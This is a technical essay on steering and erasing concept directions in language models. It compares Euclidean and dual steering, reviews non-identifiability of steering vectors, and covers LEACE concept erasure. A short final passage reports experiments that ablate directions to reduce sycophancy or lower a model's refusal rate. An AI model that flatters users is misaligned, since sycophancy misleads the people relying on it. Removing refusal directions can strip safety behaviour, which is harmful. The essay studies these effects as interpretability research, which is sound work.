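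A better test would estimate each direction from one set of words and measure its effects on a different set. It would compare Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W with γ_W, at strengths that change the target concept equally, to see which disturbs separable concepts less. Repeating the test with shuffled categories would show how much of any advantage comes from whitening alone.

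## Can the model's output probabilities supply the geometry?

A model's output probabilities can supply a geometry, but it changes with the text and doesn't determine which probe to use. In their 2026 work on softmax, Park and colleagues propose calling two context embeddings close when they give similar next-token probabilities. Under this definition, the vector that changes a concept with the fewest side effects depends on which words are likely to come next. Other work from 2026 extends the idea to the middle layers.

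### Distance as a change in probabilities

The usual measure of how much one distribution P differs from another, Q, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = the sum over all tokens y of P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)].

It is zero only when P and Q are identical, and it becomes large when tokens that are likely under P are unlikely under Q. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

For a language model, the divergence has a simple form. Let A(λ) be the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which Park and colleagues call the log-normaliser. Its gradient is the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities:

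φ(λ) = the sum over all tokens y of P(y | λ)γ(y).

This expected unembedding vector is the dual coordinate of λ. The divergence between the distributions at λ and λ′ is then

D(P_λ‖P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − φ(λ)·(λ′ − λ).

λ and φ(λ) describe the same distribution, but a straight line in one is usually a curve in the other. Suppose one text gives "Paris" a probability of 89.9%, "Berlin" 0.1% and "the" 10%, and another text swaps the two cities' probabilities. Averaging the two context embeddings averages the scores, which gives "the" about 63% and each city 19%. Averaging the expected unembedding vectors instead gives each city 45% and leaves "the" at 10%. Moving in a straight line in λ therefore tends to favour words that are plausible after both texts. Park and colleagues found the same effect with images. Halfway between the embeddings of "a black dog" and "a white dog", the most likely images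 included a black-and-white dog.

### Euclidean and dual steering

Let β be the weights of a probe on the context embedding. Euclidean steering adds the probe to the context embedding, giving λ + tβ, where t sets the strength. Dual steering looks for the context embedding whose expected unembedding vector is

φ(λ) + tβ.

This sum makes sense in any coordinates, because a probe on λ and a difference between unembedding vectors are the same kind of object.

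In a toy example, the vocabulary has three words, with "father" at (0, 0), "mother" at (1, 0) and "friend" at (1, 1). After some text, their probabilities are 68%, 2% and 30%. We want to make "mother" as likely as "father" without changing the probability of "friend". The probe β = (1, 0) perfectly measures the choice between "father" and "mother".

| Word | Before | Euclidean steering | Fixed vocabulary covariance | Dual steering |
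|---|---|---|---|---|
| father | 68% | 6% | 22% | 35% |
| mother | 2% | 6% | 22% | 35% |
| friend | 30% | 88% | 56% | 30% |

Euclidean steering raises the scores of "mother" and "friend" equally, because both have an inner product of 1 with β. "Friend" started with the higher score, so it remains more probable than "mother". Dual steering moves the expected vector from (0.32, 0.30) to (0.65, 0.30). The second coordinate is the probability of "friend", which therefore stays at 30%.

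The column for a fixed covariance uses the formula from the causal inner product, Cov(γ)⁻¹β, with each word counted once. It gives the direction (1, −0.5), which raises the score of "friend" half as much as that of "mother". A small dual step uses the same formula with a different covariance:

Cov[γ | λ]⁻¹β,

where Cov[γ | λ] weights each word by its current probability. At the start, "father" has nearly all the probability of the pair, so the score of "friend" has to stay close to that of "father", and the step is 44 degrees from β. By the end, the two parents are equally likely and the angle has fallen to 27 degrees. Even for one concept and one text, the best steering direction changes along the way.

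The two formulas agree when all words are equally likely, and they can also agree when some words are more likely than others. In the earlier example with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", both give (1, −1) for gender in every context, because the model's choices of gender and language are always independent.

### What the theorem guarantees

Park and colleagues prove that dual steering reaches a target probe score, β·λ = c, at the context embedding λ with the smallest divergence from the starting distribution, if one exists. The gradient of the divergence at λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀), where λ₀ is the starting point. At the minimum, no movement that keeps the probe score fixed can reduce the divergence, so this gradient must be parallel to β. This part of the argument works for any vector β, even a bad probe.

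The claim about side effects needs more. Park and colleagues define an off-target distribution by merging each word pair into one item, so that "father" and "mother" together count as "parent". In the example, it starts at 70% "parent" and 30% "friend". Dual steering changes this distribution as little as possible for a given probe score, under two assumptions:

- The probe is perfect. The probability of the target value is σ(β·λ + b) for every λ, including those that no real text produces.
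- The output distribution factorises. Within every pair, the two words have the same ratio of probabilities, so if "mother" is half as likely as "father", "sister" is half as likely as "brother".

The total divergence then splits into two terms:

D(P_λ₀‖P_λ) = m × (the divergence of the concept) + (the off-target divergence),

where m is the total probability of the paired words before steering. The first term is the same for every λ with the target score, so minimising the total also minimises the off-target part.

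The second assumption is restrictive. After a text about Elizabeth II and her eldest son, for example, a model might prefer "queen" to "king" but "prince" to "princess". Park and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail in practice but argue that dual steering still moves less probability to unrelated words.

They trace this to a difference in what the two methods minimise. Euclidean steering minimises the divergence with P and Q swapped, for a fixed score on the expected unembedding vector. In the matching formula, m is the probability of the paired words after steering. Moving probability away from those words lowers m, so at the minimum some probability can leak to words such as "friend".

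### The algorithm and its regulariser

In a real model, φ(λ) + tβ may be impossible to reach. The expected vector is a weighted average of unembedding vectors, so it can't leave the region they enclose. In the three-word example, t can't exceed 0.68, because "father" would need a negative probability. Park and colleagues therefore take small steps:

1. Compute the next-token probabilities and the covariance Cov[γ | λ].
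2. Solve (Cov[γ | λ] + αI)v = β for v.
3. Move λ a short distance along v, and return to step 1.

The term αI is needed because a confident model assigns nearly all its probability to a few tokens. If only "father" and "uncle" are likely, the covariance reflects the difference between those two vectors and almost nothing else. It contains no variation from male to female, so the equation has no solution without αI.

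The solution divides the probe's component along each direction by s + α, where s is the variance of the likely tokens along that direction. The step is close to the dual one when s is much larger than α and nearly Euclidean when s is much smaller. When the model starts from a confident prediction, the first steps therefore spread probability to more tokens, until some of them differ in gender and the covariance can shape the later steps.

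The regulariser thus brings back the Euclidean inner product that the method was meant to avoid. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) shows how large this effect is when the same kind of step is applied to middle layers. When Picozzi changed the coordinates and transformed the added matrix to match, the steering direction stayed the same to within 10⁻¹². Resetting that matrix to the identity in the new coordinates changed the direction substantially.

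### Tests on text and images

Park and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B with changes such as "maintain" to "maintains" and English to French. They used more than 300 word pairs and drew texts from a large web collection. For each concept, they selected texts for which the model's three most likely next tokens all belonged to the relevant side of the pairs and had a combined probability of at least 70%.

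They also tested MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images. The caption's embedding replaces λ, and the image embeddings replace the unembedding vectors. For the change from cat to dog, the counterpart of a picture of a cat with a bicycle is one of a dog with a bicycle. A picture of a cat and a dog together has no counterpart, so its probability should stay the same. But when they steered "a photo of one cat" towards dogs with the Euclidean method, the picture of both animals became the top result partway through. Dual steering moved probability directly from the cat pictures to the dog pictures.

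They compared the methods at equal probabilities of the target concept, using three measures of side effects:

- The total probability of the paired words or images, which should stay constant.
- The KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering.
- The change in the ranking of off-target items, which gives more weight to likely items and to changes near the top.

Dual steering did better on all three measures in the main tests, and Park and colleagues report the same pattern across further concepts. They present the results as curves and don't give a single number for the size of the advantage. The second measure is somewhat biased towards dual steering, because the method minimises a closely related quantity, so the ranking is a more independent check.

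Euclidean steering sometimes worked well too. Adding the probe mostly moves probability within the pairs if nearly all the probability starts on paired words and the probe scores every paired word higher than any neutral word. Even then, the ranking of off-target words could change considerably.

Euclidean steering also did well when Park and colleagues used δ, the difference in means of the context embeddings, as the probe. This makes sense because δ is a displacement, not a probe, so here dual steering adds the wrong kind of vector. Their other probe, the difference between average values of φ(λ), suits dual steering better. A fair comparison would use δ for Euclidean steering and the difference in φ for dual steering.

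The assumption of a perfect probe did not hold in these tests. The model usually assigned the target concept a lower probability on texts steered with the dual method than on unsteered texts with the same probe score. Some of the increase in probe score from steering therefore came from something other than the concept.

### Log-odds and probabilities

Park and colleagues now criticise log-odds, the measure they used in 2023 to test the causal inner product. Adding a vector can leave the log-odds of "king" against "King" unchanged while both words lose nearly all their probability to a third word. The size of a change in log-odds is also a poor guide to the change in probability. Raising the log-odds by 2 takes a word from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%.

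Probabilities are closer to what a user sees, but a vector can make a very rare word a hundred times likelier and barely affect the KL divergence if the word remains rare. The fixed vocabulary covariance counts that word as much as any other. The choice between the two covariances depends partly on which side effects matter. Current probabilities are the better guide for the next token of a particular text. The fixed covariance may be more suitable for a vector that will be used on many texts, since words that are unlikely in one may be likely in another.

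### Carrying the geometry back to middle layers

A small displacement v at layer 20 reaches the final layer as roughly Jv, where the matrix J (the Jacobian) records how much each coordinate of λ changes with each coordinate of the activation. The resulting KL divergence is about ½vᵀGv, with

G = JᵀCov[γ | λ]J.

A probe β on the context embedding becomes Jᵀβ at layer 20, and the steering direction with the least effect on the output is G⁻¹Jᵀβ, again with a regulariser. *FishBack* derives this rule, and the rule in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* is the special case where J is the identity. Picozzi checked the divergence formula in 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, from 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and every ratio lay between 0.95 and 1.22.

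"FishBack" tests the rule on three changes of verb form and compares methods at equal concept probability. The table shows the median of the other method's off-target divergence divided by FishBack's, so FishBack does better where the figure is above 1. For the two larger models, the table covers only early and middle layers.

| Model | Adding Jᵀβ directly | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.30 | 1.42 |
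| Llama-3-8B | 1.79 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.45 | 1.77 |

The advantage is not universal, since the difference in means had fewer side effects in about 30% of cases. These ratios exclude cases in which either method missed the target. The advantage over adding Jᵀβ was no longer significant at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models.

A further experiment used Cov[γ | λ] at the earlier layers without the Jacobian. This did not reliably improve on adding Jᵀβ in the two larger models, and it did worse at three of the four layers in GPT-2 Small. A covariance of unembedding vectors therefore can't simply serve as the geometry of layer 20.

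### One vector for many texts

The best direction depends on the text because J and the probabilities do. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how much it varies, using 50 concepts and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They represented each concept by a list of words and computed, for each text, the direction that best raised the probability of those words. In early layers, the directions for the same concept in different texts were nearly orthogonal. In later layers, the cosine between them was still below 0.2 for most models.

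Two directions with a low cosine may differ only in ways that don't affect the output, so Shafran and Geva also tested each text's direction on other texts. On those texts, a direction kept less than 10% of its alignment with the concept in early layers and at most 40% in later ones. Some of this variation between texts may come from the word lists, since different texts can call for different words to express the same concept.

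Averaging the geometry over several texts makes it possible to compute a vector that can be reused on new ones. Picozzi averaged G over four reference prompts, computed a vector from four others, and added it to eight new prompts. In all 24 combinations of model, objective and strength, its average effect on the new prompts was in the intended direction. It also changed the model's output on the reference prompts about 3 to 6 times less than a Euclidean vector did. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) average the final-layer covariance over the model's own continuations of a prompt. They prove that for small steering vectors, the resulting penalty has nearly the same gradient as the KL divergence over the whole reply, not just the next token.

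An averaged G can also help choose among probes of similar accuracy. Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the largest average effect on the output. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median steering score rose by 17% in Llama-3.1-8B and 118% in Gemma-2-9B. These probes often steered about as well as the difference in means. When scaled to the same length, the difference in means affected the output 26% more than ordinary probe weights did, which may be one reason it tends to steer better.

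For some concepts, a straight line may be the wrong shape. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations from one day of the week to another. The probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours when the activations moved along a straight line, but passed through the days in order when they followed a curve fitted through the average activation for each day. For questions about ages, distances along such a curve correlated at 0.999 with distances between the model's output distributions, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances.

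### What the output geometry leaves open

Many displacements at a middle layer have almost no effect on the next token. Shafran and Geva estimate that the output is sensitive to only about 23 to 47 effective dimensions, depending on the model, out of several thousand. A displacement in the remaining dimensions has almost no length under G, so G alone barely distinguishes a steering vector from the same vector with that displacement added. The regulariser, an added identity matrix, then selects whichever of the two has the smaller Euclidean length. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the identity matrix as part of the geometry rather than a numerical convenience. This choice can matter because displacements that don't affect the next token may still affect later ones.

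Dual steering also takes the probe as given, and it can magnify small differences between probes. Suppose the likely tokens have variance 1 along one coordinate and 0.01 along another, with no correlation. The probes (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) are only 6 degrees apart and may be equally accurate. Without a regulariser, the first gives the steering direction (1, 0) and the second gives (1, 10), which are 84 degrees apart. Half of the second vector's effect on the output, measured by KL divergence, comes from the second coordinate, which the first vector doesn't change. Each vector is the least disruptive way to raise its probe's score, but the output probabilities don't show which probe measures the concept.

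## Can steering or removal tests single out one direction?

Steering tests can't single out one direction, because many different vectors can change a measured behaviour by the same amount. Removal tests come closer, because a linear edit that stops every linear probe from learning a concept has to delete the difference in means, δ. But this follows from algebra and holds for any labelled dataset, so it is weak evidence about which direction the model uses.

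### Different steering vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that nobody can recover a unique steering vector from a model's outputs. Let K be the matrix that records how much each next-token score changes with each coordinate of the activation. For small α, adding αv changes the scores by about αKv. If some vector v₀ satisfies Kv₀ = 0, then

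K(v + v₀) = Kv,

so v and v + v₀ steer alike. The set of all such v₀ is the null space of K. Suppose an activation has three coordinates and the scores depend only on the first two. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 50) then have the same effect, although they are 89 degrees apart.

Trying more prompts doesn't single out one direction if the same v₀ has no effect after any of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that no amount of behavioural data would resolve the ambiguity, and that successful steering with a vector doesn't show that the vector represents a concept.

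### The tests on Llama and Qwen

They tested this at the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and took the difference in means as v. Separate text classifiers then scored the models' answers for the trait.

The main test compared answers to 100 new prompts steered by v alone with answers steered by v plus a random vector of length 1, orthogonal to v. The difference was measured as Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and anything below 0.2 was treated as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Two independent sets of 100 answers steered by the same vector would differ by about 0.11 on average, so the random vectors made hardly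 any detectable difference.

This doesn't show that the perpendicular vectors lie in a null space, though. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report the length of v. If v is 10 units long, adding a unit vector at right angles rotates it by only about 6 degrees, which most tests would miss. Increasing the steering strength doesn't make the test stricter, because it lengthens both vectors by the same factor and leaves the angle unchanged.

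It also matters how far v moves the scores from those of unsteered answers. A further difference of 0.13 is minor if v raises formality by 2 standard deviations, but it is almost half the effect if v raises formality by 0.3. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot scores for strengths from 0 to 3, but their tables compare steered answers only with each other.

Their second comparison, between v and the first principal component of the same activations, has the same problem. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, while Cohen's d never exceeded 0.26 in size. The −0.54 was for sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath consider this the most striking case because two vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions had similar effects. But if v reliably made the answers more positive, a vector that points partly the opposite way should tend to make them more negative. The two could have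 had similar effects because the second vector's other components offset this, or because neither vector changed sentiment much.

Several results also exceed the 0.2 threshold. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tried 50 random vectors for each trait, the average Cohen's d was above 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model, with a maximum of 0.29. In a test of new topics and genres, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so noisier scores would normally make it smaller. A result below 0.2 would show equivalence only if the uncertainty around the estimate also stayed within a margin small enough to ignore.

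An appendix contains a better test, in which the orthogonal vector is as long as v. The table shows how far the next-token scores moved when v was added, and then when the orthogonal vector was added on top of v.

| Trait | Qwen, adding v | Qwen, adding the second vector | Llama, adding v | Llama, adding the second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
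| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

The second vector moved the scores 85–105% as far as v did in Qwen and 54–84% as far in Llama. A vector in the null space would have barely moved them. These distances may overstate the effect on the probabilities, because they include changes that raise every token's score equally, which softmax cancels out.

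Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the same data differently, as a sign that orthogonal additions are less disruptive. They divide the second vector's effect by the distance between the scores under v and under an unrelated random vector of the same length, and the ratios are all below 1, ranging from 0.47 to 0.73. But v is √2 times as far from an unrelated vector of equal length as it is from v plus an orthogonal vector of that length. If all directions mattered equally, the ratio would therefore be 1/√2, or about 0.71, and in Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73. The lower ratios in Llama can be explained by v's larger effect there than that of the random additions, which increases the distance they divide by.

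### Is there an exact null space?

An exact null space that all prompts share is unlikely. The matrix K is the product of the unembedding matrix and J, the Jacobian from the middle layer to the context embedding. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) explains that a model's token scores lie in a space of at most d dimensions, and of exactly d if the unembedding matrix has full rank. It normally does when there are many more tokens than dimensions, and every change to the context embedding then changes some score. The causal inner product already requires full rank, since Cov(γ) would otherwise have no inverse.

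The layers in between don't obviously create a null space either. Each block normalises its input, so some changes to the activation don't affect the block's output. But the block adds its output to the activation instead of replacing it, so those changes still reach later layers. The final normalisation does remove the length of the last activation, apart from the effect of a tiny constant. Moving the activation along its own direction therefore has almost no effect, but that direction generally differs from text to text.

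An approximate null space is much more plausible than an exact one. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports that the Jacobian from the first to the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B has an effective rank of 6.7, out of 4,096 dimensions. For the last layer alone, it is about 436. A low effective rank means that a few directions dominate, but the others can still have an effect. If one direction had an effect of 100 and the remaining 4,095 had an effect of 1 each, the effective rank would be about 20, even though no direction would be null.

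There may be no natural boundary between the directions that matter and those that don't. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computes exact Jacobians from the middle to the last block of four models, on 96 prompts, and fits power laws to the strengths of the leading directions. Under a power law, strength falls gradually from one direction to the next and never reaches zero.

A direction that barely affects the output on one prompt can matter on another, so using many prompts can also increase the number of directions that affect the output. This is relevant to steering because a steering vector has to work on many prompts. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) averaged over prompts and estimated that 1,990 of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions at layer 12 affect the output. This estimate is very rough. It comes from counting sparse autoencoder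 features, and its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, with the upper end more than twice the number of dimensions the model has.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. In Llama, they found only 57 to 63 dimensions with appreciable variance. If they kept one activation per prompt, the activations could vary along at most 200 dimensions, so at least 95% of the 4,096 would have shown no variance regardless of how the model works. A model can also be very sensitive to a direction along which its activations rarely vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between the covariance and Jacobian null spaces.

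Their main conclusion holds even without a null space if the test measures only a trait. If a test gives one formality score for each of 100 prompts, then to first order, prompt i's score depends on the steering vector v only through gᵢ·v, where gᵢ is the gradient of that score. Adding to v any vector v₀ orthogonal to all 100 gradients therefore leaves the scores unchanged, and in Llama these vectors form a space of at least 3,996 dimensions. They may well change the model's output in other ways, but a formality test won't detect that. Recording the full next-token probabilities would rule out most of them in principle, but in practice the weakest effects would be hard to distinguish from rounding errors and the nonlinear effects of steering by a finite amount.

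### What a linear eraser has to delete

Removal tests delete a direction instead of adding it. If the concept then becomes unreadable, or a behaviour stops, the direction seems to be necessary, not just one of many that can steer the model.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a concept is unreadable to linear probes exactly when its classes have the same mean. Unreadable means that no linear probe has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss such as the one in logistic regression. Because the loss is convex, replacing each activation with its class mean never raises a linear probe's average loss. If the means are the same, this replacement makes all the activations identical, so the probe can do no better than a constant guess. If the means differ, a small weight vector along δ beats the best constant guess.

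This determines what a linear eraser must delete. Multiplying every activation by a matrix P turns the difference between the class means into Pδ. Linear probes therefore fail if and only if

Pδ = 0.

An eraser that deletes only one dimension has the form

h − (w·h)δ/(w·δ),

after subtracting the overall mean from h. The vector δ is fixed up to scale, but the probe w can be any vector with w·δ ≠ 0. So the removal test fixes the displacement but not the probe.

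LEACE includes an example with four equally common points. The points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) belong to one class, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) to the other. The second coordinate minus the first gives the class exactly, so (−1, 1) is a perfect probe. After projecting out that direction, a new probe can still reach 75% accuracy. The difference between the class means is (0, 2), and after projecting that out, no probe does better than chance.

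The French–Spanish example is similar. Projecting out the discriminant, which makes only three errors in ten million, leaves the class means far enough apart for a new probe to reach 92% accuracy. Projecting out δ reduces every probe to 50%, so the direction that classifies a concept most accurately can be the wrong one to remove.

### Optimal under every inner product

Many choices of w make linear probes fail, so LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least on average. It measures change as squared length under an inner product M, and proves that the same eraser is best for every M. In coordinates where M is diagonal, the average squared change is a weighted sum with one term per coordinate. Each row of the eraser's matrix P affects only one term, so a single P can minimise every term at once, whatever the weights.

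The claim is correct, but the data's covariance still enters the answer. For a concept with two values, the optimal eraser uses

w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where Σ is the pooled covariance of the activations. It therefore reads with the linear discriminant and deletes along δ. In the four-point example, it replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, at an average squared change of 1. Setting the second coordinate to zero removes the concept just as thoroughly but costs 2. Activations from other texts would have a different Σ and could give a different eraser. The proof also requires the same M for every activation, so it doesn't cover the output geometry from the last section, which changes with the text.

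When the label of every activation is known, the best edit no longer depends on the covariance. The research group EleutherAI shows that, for two equally common classes, the best edit adds ½δ to one class and subtracts ½δ from the other. This edit is also optimal for every M. However, it depends on the label, so it can leave traces of the label that a nonlinear network can detect. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

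The choice of w strongly affects removal tests of how much a model relies on a concept. The LEACE study removed information about parts of speech at every layer of seven language models. LLaMA 7B's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with orthogonal projection, although both methods delete the same mean differences. Deleting random directions instead left the loss at 0.69, so the model probably relies on parts of speech. But orthogonal projection makes this reliance look much greater, presumably because it also destroys other information.

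The removal method can also change which layer seems to matter. In BERT, an older language model, LEACE removed part-of-speech information by erasing 17 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 11. Iterative nullspace projection erased 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6.

### What the linear guarantee leaves behind

A concept can remain easy to detect even when the class means coincide. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for Spanish and −1 for French, and another is 1 for formal text and −1 for informal text. The languages are equally common, but 80% of the Spanish texts are formal and only 20% of the French ones are. LEACE then sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves these values in the second:

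| Text | Remaining value |
|---|---|
| Formal Spanish | 0.4 |
| Informal Spanish | −1.6 |
| Formal French | 1.6 |
| Informal French | −0.4 |

The values for both languages average zero, so logistic regression returns a constant guess. Classifying every positive value as Spanish would still be 80% accurate. Logistic regression misses this rule because it minimizes a convex loss, and accuracy isn't one. A nonlinear probe could identify all four groups perfectly, and so could the later layers of a language model.

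He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found this kind of leakage in embeddings of chest X-rays. They used LEACE to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis. Probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They also prove that when two binary concepts are associated, no edit that keeps the second linearly readable can equalise the first concept's means both overall and within each value of the second. So "removing the concept" can mean different things, which can require deleting different directions. LEACE's guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser, because the means of new data will differ slightly.

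### The worst-case argument for difference in means

EleutherAI also gives an argument for steering with δ that doesn't assume the labels match the model's own concept. Suppose a later layer computes a value for some concept as β·h plus a constant, with β unknown. For example, the concept might be what people commonly believe, while the labels record what is true. The argument assumes only that this value predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess does.

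Therefore β·δ > 0, since otherwise the reader's average score would be no higher on positive examples than on negative ones, and a constant guess would do at least as well. Conversely, any β with β·δ > 0 beats a constant guess after suitable rescaling. Adding δ therefore raises the score of every possible reader, and no vector in a different direction does this.

In the French–Spanish example, the reader (1, 2) classifies the texts with 85% accuracy. Adding δ = (6, 0) raises its score by 6, but adding the discriminant (1, −0.8), a nearly perfect probe, lowers it by 0.6. So steering with a nearly perfect probe could push the model the wrong way.

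The result needs no inner product, because it depends only on the sign of β·δ. But it guarantees only the sign of the effect, which can be arbitrarily small because some readers have a β nearly orthogonal to δ. The direction δ is also unique only because the result allows for very poor readers. If the model's reader had to be at least 99% accurate in this example, adding the discriminant would always raise its score too.

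The argument also assumes that the concept is read out by a linear function, but the layers after a middle layer are nonlinear. And it doesn't rule out changes to other concepts, such as formality, that differ between the two sets of examples.

### Is the direction necessary?

The 2023 project *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* tested directions for classification, steering and removal. The dataset contains pairs of short scenarios, each with one more pleasant than the other. In Llama-2-7b-chat, logistic regression classified the pairs best, with about 83% accuracy. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" reached about 78%, and even random directions reached about 60%. Most directions could steer the tone of the model's text, although logistic regression did much worse than the others in later layers.

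Removal gave a different ranking. The project removed each direction by projecting it out, then trained a new probe on what was left. Removing the logistic regression direction, or the one from "Love" and "Hate", did not visibly change the new probe's accuracy. Removing the difference in means lowered it about as much as LEACE did. The accuracy stayed somewhat above 50% because the new probe was trained on separate examples. On the examples used to compute δ, it fell to about 50%, as the theorem predicts.

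The project treats this as a test of whether the model needs a direction to understand the concept. But δ would pass on the original examples whether or not the model used it. Even if someone labelled the scenarios at random, projecting out the resulting δ would stop linear probes from learning those labels. A test of necessity has to measure the model's behaviour instead.

Experiments posted on a forum in 2026 removed each direction while the model was running and checked whether refusal or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, became less common. In Llama-3, removing δ reduced sycophancy, while removing the logistic regression direction had no clear effect. In Gemma-2, removing the logistic regression direction lowered the refusal rate, but removing δ raised it by 3 percentage points, probably because δ contained some other difference between the prompts. After δ was corrected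 for the largest source of variation within the classes, removing it lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. So neither estimator reliably finds a direction that the behaviour depends on.

A model may still use a direction even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose later layers make the model write Spanish whenever either of two coordinates is high. Raising either one steers the model, but removing one changes nothing if the other is also high, even though the model uses both. Later layers may also rebuild what an edit has removed. Work from 2025 found that a multi-dimensional cone of directions can mediate a single behaviour, so even if a direction passes all these tests, many nearby directions may pass them too.
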